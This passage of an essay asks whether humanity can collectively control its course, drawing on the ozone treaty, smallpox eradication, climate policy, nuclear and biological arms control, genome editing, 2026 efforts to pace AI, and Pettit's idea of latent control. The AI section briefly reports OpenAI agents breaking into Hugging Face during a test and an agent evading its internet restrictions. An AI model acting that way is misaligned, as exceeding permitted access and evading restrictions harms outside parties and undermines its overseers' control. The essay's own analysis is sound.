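
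But the substitutes were partly a result of regulation. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when it thought new limits were unlikely, and resumed the research as limits became likely. In 1987 there was still no good replacement for many uses. The atmospheric scientist Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the protocol to work as well as it has.

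The objection is still largely right about what the case can prove. Governments did control CFCs, but they gave up little to do so, which doesn't establish that they could give up something that made them much richer or stronger in war.

### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication required far more fieldwork. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958, and the member states adopted the goal the following year. For several years they gave it little money. In 1966 they approved, by a margin of two votes, an intensified programme with an annual budget of $2.4 million. Smallpox was then infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about 2 million of them.

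The WHO began its campaign against smallpox with mass vaccination. If each infected person would infect *R* others in a population without immunity, an epidemic dies out once a share 1 − 1/*R* of the people are immune. *R* is about 5 for smallpox, so the share is 80 per cent, which was also the WHO's vaccination target. But the formula holds only if people mix evenly. In crowded parts of South Asia, the disease kept spreading among people the vaccinators had missed.

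In late 1966, the American doctor William Foege didn't have enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in eastern Nigeria, so his team looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them. This worked because smallpox spreads fairly slowly, mostly after the victim has a visible rash, and the vaccine can protect someone even a few days after exposure. The WHO then made this method central to its eradication campaign. In India, health workers visited about 100 million homes. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

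The campaign meets all four conditions. Its goal was explicit, and it succeeded only because every affected country did its part. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War. An American, Donald Henderson, ran the programme, which relied on more than a billion doses of Soviet vaccine. China, which was outside the WHO until 1972, had already eliminated the disease by itself. The campaign's organisers often corrected their approach, as they did when they changed their method.

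Smallpox also probably would not have disappeared without a global campaign. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but more than 160 years later the disease was still common in Asia and Africa. Individual countries could eliminate it, but travellers could bring it back, so each had to keep vaccinating for as long as the virus survived anywhere.

So far, people have eradicated only one disease besides smallpox, the cattle plague rinderpest, in 2011. Other diseases have been harder to eradicate because smallpox had unusual weaknesses. It infected only humans, nearly everyone who had it was visibly ill, and one dose of a vaccine that kept well in the heat gave long protection. Most polio infections cause no symptoms, so health workers can't simply look for patients and vaccinate their neighbours. The polio campaign began in 1988 and has cost many billions of dollars, but the wild virus was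 still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025. An earlier WHO campaign against malaria failed in the 1960s, partly because mosquitoes became resistant to insecticide.

### Climate change

Climate policy formally meets the first condition. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Nearly every country joined, but the United States, the second-largest emitter, left in January 2026.

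The world is far from meeting its goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports the latest estimates from the UN Environment Programme. Emissions in 2025 were equivalent to about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly the same as in 2024. The world would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent by 2035 to have an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100 after overshooting it. Governments' pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent.

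| | Global emissions in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| If emissions stay at their 2025 level | 58 |
| If governments keep every pledge | 50–52 |
| Path back to 1.5°C by 2100 | 32 |

Many governments are not on course to keep even these pledges. UNEP expects warming of up to 2.8°C this century under current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges and continue similar efforts afterwards. The gap between pledges and policies has narrowed, but mainly because UNEP no longer counts the American pledge.

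The Paris Agreement contains most of a control loop. Scientists measure emissions every year, and governments review progress and submit new pledges every five years. But each government decides what to pledge, and nobody penalizes a state that falls short or leaves. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. The UN climate summit in Antalya ended in November 2026 without its usual political decision. Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* calls this the first such failure since 2009.

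People have still had an influence. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster since the Paris Agreement than forecasters expected, and that UNEP reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions. This is partial control by particular governments. Climate change also gives some support to the historical version of the sceptics' argument, because governments have agreed on a goal for decades and kept missing it, though their failure would be stronger evidence if they had tried harder.

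### Barrett on why the incentives differ

The economist Scott Barrett attributes the different results to what each government stands to gain. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argues that a treaty between sovereign states has to be self-enforcing, since no one can make a state join or stay. His reasoning applies to the ten states that share a polluted sea, where a state that restrains itself gives up 3 and provides every state with a benefit of 1.

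Suppose that states can choose whether to join a treaty, and that its members do whatever is best for them as a group. With five members, each would get 5 − 3 = 2. If one left, the other four would still gain by continuing, so the state that left would get 4 without contributing. It therefore leaves. With four members, each gets 1. If another left, the remaining three would only break even, and if they then gave up, the state that left would get 0, so it stays. The treaty ends up with four of the ten states as members, and the ten together get 28 instead of the 70 they could have had.

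Trade measures can change this. Suppose members stop trading with outsiders, and each lost trading partner lowers a state's payoff by 0.5, whether that state is a member or an outsider.

| Other states that have joined | Payoff for joining | Payoff for staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 4.5 |

Once seven states have joined, the other three want to join too. The dilemma has become an assurance problem with a tipping point, and once all ten have joined, the trade ban hurts no one. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol worked much like this. To avoid starting with too few members, its negotiators let it take effect only after at least 11 states with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. The threat of a trade ban was believable because members' own manufacturers wanted protection from cheap imports made with CFCs.

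It also helped that the United States stood to gain far more from the Montreal Protocol than it would spend. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of almost $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States was big enough that it would have gained almost $1.4 trillion even if it had acted alone.

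Barrett calls smallpox a weakest-link problem because the outcome depends on the country that does least to stop the disease. The intensified campaign cost about $300 million, of which foreign donors paid roughly a third. The United States had been spending about $150 million a year to keep smallpox out, so it could have paid for the whole campaign and recovered the money in about two years. Helping the weakest countries was therefore worthwhile, but countries were still tempted to let others pay, and the programme was short of money for most of its life.

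Governments have much less incentive to act on climate change than they had to protect the ozone layer. The result depends on the total emissions of all countries, so each government is tempted, like the states around the polluted sea, to leave the cuts to others. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the figures for ozone with an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it benefits of $12 billion. More recent estimates of climate damage are much higher and clean energy is far cheaper, so the comparison now exaggerates the difference. Trade measures are also harder to use. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't inspect a shirt to find out how much coal was burned to make it, and almost every product takes some fossil fuel to make.

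### Whose choice was it, and what did it change?

A few governments dominated the early ozone negotiations, and only 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol at first. But China and India, which had almost two fifths of the world's people, refused to join until they got better terms, so they did more than sign what great powers had drafted. Each WHO member state had one vote on smallpox, although many of those governments had never faced a free election. The historian Paul Greenough has documented that during the campaign, vaccinators in India and Bangladesh sometimes broke into homes and vaccinated people by force.

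In both cases governments made the choice, and they represented their citizens unevenly. This counts as issue-level control by humanity if governments can fairly act for their people, and falls short of it wherever they cannot. It also refutes the conceptual version of the sceptics' argument, unless its defenders insist that humanity can act only through a decision by every individual, a standard that no democracy has ever met.

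Neither success changed the overall direction of civilization. People bought more refrigerators and air conditioners after 1987 than before, but the new ones used different gases. Eradication saved millions of lives, but it didn't require anyone to change how they farmed, traded or governed. Hanson's analogy of a swimmer who dodges the rocks but can't choose the river fits both achievements quite well.

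Preventing severe ozone loss changed humanity's trajectory, even though it let people go on living much as they had before. If the ozone layer had thinned as far as it does in Newman and colleagues' simulation, farming and life outdoors would have become much harder almost everywhere. Phasing out fossil fuels would come closer to choosing a new course, because it would change how people everywhere travel, heat their homes and make things.

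## Has humanity ever given up a technology that offers a large advantage?

People gave up CFCs once they could buy substitutes that were nearly as good. Barnett and colleagues think nobody can prevent a technology that has no such substitute and offers a quick, overwhelming advantage.

In a good counterexample, many states could have built a technology that would soon have made them richer or stronger, but they left it alone for a long time even though they had nothing comparable. Their reasons matter too, since a government that cancels a weapon because it doesn't work hasn't shown restraint.

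### The spread of nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as the real test, and these weapons are plainly useful. In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's foreign minister, said that if India built a bomb, his people would eat grass to get one of their own.

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were seven by 1975, counting India, which had tested a device the year before. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

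The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It let the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons but required them to pursue negotiations on disarmament. All other members renounced the bomb and accepted inspections. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Inspectors did not discover a secret nuclear programme in Iraq, a member state, until after the Gulf War of 1991, and governments then agreed to give them wider powers. North Korea is the only state that has renounced nuclear weapons under the treaty and later built them.

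Kennedy's warning is a poor measure of what the treaty achieved, because many countries that could have built a bomb may not have wanted one. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that few leaders have ever been determined to get the bomb. Still, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. If each programme belonged to a different state, 22 to 29 of them, or over 70 per cent, ended without a lasting arsenal. But the count includes governments that only considered a bomb as well as those that spent years working on one.

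Governments decided against nuclear weapons for different reasons. The United States made South Korea and Taiwan give up their programmes by threatening to withdraw its support. Japan and West Germany relied on American protection instead of building their own bombs. Sweden had no such guarantee and worked towards a bomb for about twenty years. It dropped the idea in the 1960s, partly because of opposition at home and partly because its officials came to think that a bomb would make the country a target. South Africa is the only state that has dismantled nuclear weapons it built itself. It took apart its six bombs around 1990, when Cuban troops were leaving Angola and white minority rule was ending.

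Restraint can also harm the country that practices it. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads from the Soviet Union and sent them to Russia by 1996, in return for assurances that Russia, the United States and Britain would respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had the codes to launch the missiles, so it gave up less than a working arsenal of that size, but other governments may still conclude that disarming is dangerous.

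Barnett and colleagues are right that nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, but they are less convincing about how the weapons spread. Many industrial countries could build a bomb, and most of them have gone without one for over half a century, including some with no nuclear ally. This is substantial restraint, although the states that did most to enforce it kept their own weapons.

### Why no one has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

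The nuclear powers have also refrained from using nuclear weapons in war since the bombing of Nagasaki. The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that each side expects the other to strike back. This explains why the United States and the Soviet Union didn't attack each other, but not why the United States held back in Vietnam or Britain in the Falklands, where the enemy had no nuclear weapons.

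The political scientist Nina Tannenwald offers another explanation in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She argues that people came to see any use of nuclear weapons as unacceptable, and that American leaders felt bound by this taboo even when they resented it. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained of the taboo and said the government would have to remove it. By the Gulf War of 1991, she thinks, most officials had accepted it themselves.

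But nuclear weapons may have been of little use in these wars. In a secret 1967 study for the Pentagon, four physicists concluded that nuclear strikes in Vietnam would have few good targets and might lead the Soviet Union to arm the guerrillas with similar weapons. Public opposition to nuclear strikes also looks weaker than a taboo would require. In 2015, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save 20,000 American soldiers. About 60 per cent said they would approve of the strike even if it killed two million Iranian civilians.

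Tannenwald's evidence shows that leaders took the taboo seriously, but the taboo is hard to separate from their fear of setting a precedent that others would follow. Luck could also account for part of the record of non-use. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had a 44 per cent chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without it. The nuclear powers also haven't renounced the advantage the weapons give them, since they rely every day on the threat of using them.

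### Arms control since New START

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled their older ones. New START, their last nuclear arms control treaty, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each to inspect the other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. According to ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility*, the two countries still follow some Cold War measures to reduce the risk of accidental war, but China has almost no such agreements with the United States.

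On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that they agreed to no cuts and set no timetable. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985, two years before they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. However, Lewis (2026) points out in *The 700 Club* that the three countries had also used them in January 2022, together with Britain and France. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and hinted at nuclear retaliation against anyone who interfered.

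Lewis suggests that all three countries pledge to stay within the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which none of them currently exceeds. Governments can count missiles and bombers by satellite, without inspections. The pledge would not limit warheads, so China could continue to catch up. The three governments would give up almost nothing at first, but the pledge could matter later, because military build-ups are hard to stop once governments have committed money to them.

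### Biological weapons

In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. His advisers considered them slow and unpredictable, since the wind could carry germs back to the troops who had released them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, while cheap biological weapons would mainly help states that couldn't afford nuclear ones. The United States could therefore easily do without biological weapons, but they still had some military value. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had indicated that a single aircraft could infect people across a very large area.

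The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and nearly every state has joined it. It does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, had a veto.

Soviet leaders greatly expanded their biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. They hid much of it in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Soviet military scientists also turned smallpox into a weapon while Soviet vaccine was helping the WHO to eradicate the disease. Western governments learned the size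 of the programme from a defector in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later said he had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found them idle. If his superiors believed the same, the two countries had an assurance problem that earlier visits might have solved. If they wanted an advantage regardless of what the Americans did, only a reliable penalty would have stopped them. Inspections would have helped in either case, but they are difficult because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons. Governments spent most of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose honest companies' secrets.

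Most members seem to have kept their promise, though nobody can be sure. The Soviet case shows that a government can break an unverified ban on an enormous scale for nearly two decades. Yet the Soviet Union gained little, since a weapon that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. Most other governments probably had little interest in biological weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence that a similar treaty could stop them from building something they badly wanted.

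### Cloning and heritable genome editing

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies. In 2005 the UN General Assembly called on governments to prohibit all human cloning, but the declaration is not binding and the vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. The United States still has no federal ban. Nobody has shown that they have cloned a human being.

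The technique was also unappealing. Producing Dolly took 277 reconstructed eggs, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy infants. Most infertile couples have other ways to become parents. A government that cloned its best physicists would have to wait a generation for the clones to grow up and would still have to educate them. Moral revulsion strengthened the bans, but Barnett and colleagues are right that cloning offers no quick advantage, so the case is weak evidence about whether people can resist a technology that does.

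Heritable genome editing is a more tempting technology. It changes the DNA of an embryo, so the child can pass the changes on. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly allowed it.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. The girls' father had the virus, but clinics already had a safe way to prevent fathers from passing it on. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, though several foreign colleagues had known about it beforehand and not stopped him. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos. Existing restrictions had not prevented his experiment,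 but no one has announced another birth from an edited embryo since a third child was born from his work in 2019.

Commercial interest has grown since then. In 2025 the American start-ups Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio said they were working towards heritable editing. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it would begin with safety research. The same year, scientific and industry groups that work on gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

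Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one, so editing currently adds little. That could change if scientists learn to alter many genes at once. Peter Visscher and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2025 that a relatively small number of edits could greatly reduce a person's risk of common illnesses such as heart disease. If wealthy parents could buy such protection for their children, or believed they could buy intelligence, the bans would be much harder to maintain than they have been so far. A single country that allowed editing might be enough to supply customers from everywhere else.

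### Technologies that nobody built

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though he says many need much further analysis. The examples in his Verfassungsblog essay include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and a 10-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller proposed, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. People in England did not pursue mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

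He thinks such cases are easy to overlook because people remember the weapons that governments built better than the plans they cancelled. People may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count a project as an example of restraint when it was dropped because it was a bad idea. No military target required Teller's bomb. The US military put a belt of copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals, and it worked, but communications satellites soon did the job better. Verfassungsblog attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but their short range is at least as good an explanation. It also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, although villagers there owned thousands of guns. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to establish, and claims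 only that concern about risks, treaties or public opinion was decisive in a few cases.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter standard. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. Nixon's decision does not meet that standard, because he expected to lose little by it and wanted to protect his own country.

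Human challenge trials of Covid-19 vaccines are a better candidate. In these trials, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, which can show within weeks whether a vaccine works. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part in 2020, and an earlier vaccine could have saved many lives and made its manufacturer a great deal of money. Yet none of the leading manufacturers tested its vaccine this way before approval, partly because many doctors and regulators thought it wrong to infect healthy people with a disease that had no reliable treatment. The potential gain was large and quick, so this case is a problem for Barnett and colleagues. They could reply that the companies were able to use ordinary trials instead, which produced results by November 2020.

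Maas warns against drawing much comfort about AI from his list. Governments found it easier to abandon projects that took many years to produce anything useful, or that a single institution controlled. But many companies are developing AI at once, and they can sell each improvement as they make it.

### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the risk that AI systems will soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can control them. The statement says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

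Other proposals and promises followed:

| Measure | What it involves | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | A halt to some training of its most capable models | Only OpenAI |
| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls and outside auditors at six companies | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| US–China dialogue, agreed in September | Talks between the two governments about advanced AI | Nobody |
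| Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November | A later start to training its next model | Only Anthropic |
| Casar–Sanders bill | A permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI | The US government, if Congress passes it |

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acted in response to incidents involving its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent evaded its internet restrictions.

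Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in September calling for slower AI development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, the head of rival company OpenAI, said he agreed that pacing is needed. Amodei noted that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

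In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei proposed that the law should restrict the use of AI to build better AI. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its next ones, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei did not say what those levels should be. The restrictions would be binding if Congress adopted them. He described Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

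Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when the work is good enough to resume. The blog's author still believes the schedule did change, because Anthropic had told investors about a delay in October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The company kept releasing other models in the meantime.

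The delay is also small compared with the speed of development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all work stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at that speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier speed.

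Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sets an example of caution while racing towards superintelligence, and so leads others to race too. Representative Greg Casar, who proposed the ban with Senator Bernie Sanders, also thinks slowing down is not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

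The fear of losing to China may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. On these figures, a six-week delay would shorten the American lead by at most about a fifth. The United States could then restrain its own companies without waiting for an agreement with China, though the estimate depends on how much Chinese companies gain from copying.

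The two governments have so far agreed mainly to talk. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that they would meet for the dialogue by November. After the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement includes this agreement, and that Trump opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. The US government did issue binding rules on AI that week. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the rules restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected to them.

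## Does a capacity for collective action that is rarely used count as control?

So far, the United States and China have agreed to little on AI beyond talking about it, but they might do far more if something frightened them enough. People who think humanity is in control often have this kind of unused capacity in mind. They accept that nobody steers civilization from day to day, but believe that people would step in if it went badly off course, which would be a latent form of control.

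### Pettit's cowboy

Pettit calls this virtual control. In his example, a cowboy lets his cattle wander as long as they keep roughly to the route, and rides over only when some of them stray. He controls where the herd goes even though he may do nothing for hours.

Pettit (2024) explains in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* that controlling a result means bringing it about robustly, so that it would still have happened in different circumstances. An air conditioner controls a room's temperature because it would have kept the room within the set limits even if the day had been hotter. An idle air conditioner is therefore in control if it would switch on when needed, but an unplugged one isn't, even if the room happens to be just as comfortable.

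Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. Nothing pushes the ball off course, so it never touches the posts. The posts explain why the ball would be hard to divert, but not why it goes straight. Latent control over civilization would be similar. Even if Murphy and Turchin are right about what drove history, people might still have been able to stop it from leading to outcomes they found intolerable.

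A cowboy who is doing nothing has control only if three conditions hold:

1. He would notice if the herd strayed.
2. He would want to bring it back.
3. He could do so in time.

A sleeping cowboy fails the first condition, one who has taken a rustler's bribe fails the second, and one with a lame horse fails the third. How much time people have depends on how fast a problem grows. If it doubles every *d* days, people notice it at size *n*, and they can't reverse it beyond size *c*, they have *d* × log₂(*c*/*n*) days to act. If they notice it at 1 per cent of *c*, they have 20 days to act on an epidemic that doubles every three days, and 66 years to act on a problem that doubles every ten years.

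Setting up an institution and then leaving it alone is not enough to control it. Pettit argues that people control a citizens' assembly chosen by lot because they set it up expecting it to reflect what they want. *democracy setup and control* (2007), a blog post, objects that they have no further influence on the assembly after that. They are like a cowboy who builds a fence and rides away. The fence may hold the herd for years, but he won't be there to move it when the grass runs out. The UN's founders are in the same position, so latent control over what it does now would have to belong to people who can still overrule or reform it.

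### "It could if it tried"

The second condition for latent control requires that the controller would actually want to intervene. If ability were enough, humanity would have plenty of latent control, since Collins thinks a group can be able to do things without being able to make decisions. In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with such a horror of blood that he can't bring himself to choose a red sweet. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't choose to, so it is misleading to say that he could take it. "Humanity could stop this if it tried" may be true but misleading in the same way, since nothing would lead everyone to try.

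Humanity is less incapable than Lehrer's character, because governments can negotiate a shared plan. But negotiations take years, and this delay counts against humanity meeting the third condition.

Individual people do have a kind of control that they rarely use. Pettit thinks they mostly act from habit, friendship or politeness without considering their own advantage. When a decision threatens to harm their interests seriously, however, "alarm bells" ring and they begin to calculate. He uses this to explain why some patterns of behaviour are so hard to change. American slaveholders often justified slavery on religious grounds, but if their faith in that justification had wavered, most of them would have kept holding slaves out of economic interest. Similarly, subjects of an oppressive state who lost their other reasons for obeying might still leave rebellion to others.

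These examples support the sceptics, because people who each protect their own interests can keep one another in a multipolar trap, as the fish farm owners do in Alexander's example.

### The American war economy

An unused capacity for collective action looks the same as no capacity at all, so emergencies are a better test of whether it exists. The Second World War is often cited as an example of what people can do when they have to.

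In 1940 the United States spent about 2 per cent of its national income on the military. By 1943 it was spending about 42 per cent, according to figures compiled by the economic historian Mark Harrison. American companies made more than three million cars in 1941. The government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and the companies made 139 cars in 1943. The car factories switched to making tanks, trucks and aircraft engines, and by 1944 Ford's plant at Willow Run in Michigan was finishing about one bomber an hour.

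Americans had known about the danger for years. In May 1940, while Germany was overrunning France, President Franklin Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year. But in August 1941 the House of Representatives passed an extension of conscripts' army service by only one vote. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later, and serious opposition to the war collapsed.

The government could then act because it had powers over its citizens that nobody has over humanity. It conscripted about ten million men, rationed petrol and told factories what to make, so citizens could not easily leave the sacrifice to their neighbours. It also had a strong reason to act alone, because a country that arms itself against an invader gets most of the benefit itself, unlike one that cuts its carbon emissions.

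The war is poor evidence about humanity as a whole, because states were mobilizing against each other. Governments achieved some of the most impressive organization in history, but together they produced one of its worst outcomes. In January 1942, 26 governments pledged their full resources to defeating Germany, Italy and Japan. On Harrison's figures, Germany devoted about 70 per cent of its national income to the war in 1943. Much of what each side built went to destroying what the other had built.

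### COVID-19

COVID-19 is a fairer test because the threat was a virus and every country faced it. Chinese scientists published its genome on 11 January 2020, and the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. Most governments in Europe and the Americas waited until March to impose serious restrictions. They then moved quickly, and by early April about half of the world's people were under orders or official advice to stay at home. Corinne Le Quéré and colleagues estimated that daily carbon dioxide emissions briefly fell 17 per cent below their 2019 average, a far larger drop than any climate treaty has produced. No government had planned this drop, and emissions soon recovered.

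Nearly the whole world acted against Covid-19 at once, without having decided to do so together. Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues found that almost 80 per cent of the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the same measures within two weeks in March 2020. Governments were largely copying one another. They also competed for supplies, and by late April the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and territories restricting exports of goods such as masks and medicines.

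Covid-19 vaccines were developed in record time. Moderna injected its first volunteer nine weeks after the virus's genome was published, and Britain approved Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 2 December 2020. The previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine in the 1960s.

The WHO and its partners set up COVAX to share Covid-19 vaccines fairly. It was supposed to buy vaccines for the world and first supply each country with enough for 20 per cent of its people. But by November 2020, rich countries with 14 per cent of the world's population had already reserved about half of the doses on order. India, home to COVAX's main supplier, stopped most exports in the spring of 2021, when its own hospitals were overflowing. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of that year but delivered fewer than half. By then, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had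 received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

Governments behaved as Pettit's alarm bells would suggest. They supported fair shares of vaccines in principle, but put their own citizens first when those citizens were dying. This is understandable, since a minister who sent scarce vaccines abroad would have had to explain the decision to voters who had lost their parents.

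| Condition | American mobilization | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Would notice | Met years before Pearl Harbor | Met within weeks, although the virus was already spreading |
| Would want to intervene | Met only in part until the attack | Met by most governments, mainly on behalf of their own people |
| Could do so in time | In time to win the war but not to prevent it | In time to save many lives but not to contain the virus |

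The WHO estimates that there were about 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Getting a pandemic under control only after losses on that scale still shows some control, but not enough to rely on in the next one without knowing what has changed.

### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments tried to learn from the COVID-19 pandemic, as people who control something should. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement. Under its sharing scheme, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produce during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. The agreement doesn't allow the WHO to order lockdowns or vaccinations. The United States, which paid for much of the vaccine development in 2020, left the WHO in January 2026.

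The agreement is not yet in force because countries can't sign or ratify it until they settle an annex on how to share dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains. They failed to finish the annex by May 2026. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* describes the main dispute in July. Developed countries wanted companies and researchers to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, which would leave developing countries handing over their data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines.

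In September the negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that their positions were converging, and that a few delegations said there was general agreement that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. On 13 November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. If governments meet it, they can start ratifying the agreement more than seven years after the WHO declared the emergency. Sixty governments must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

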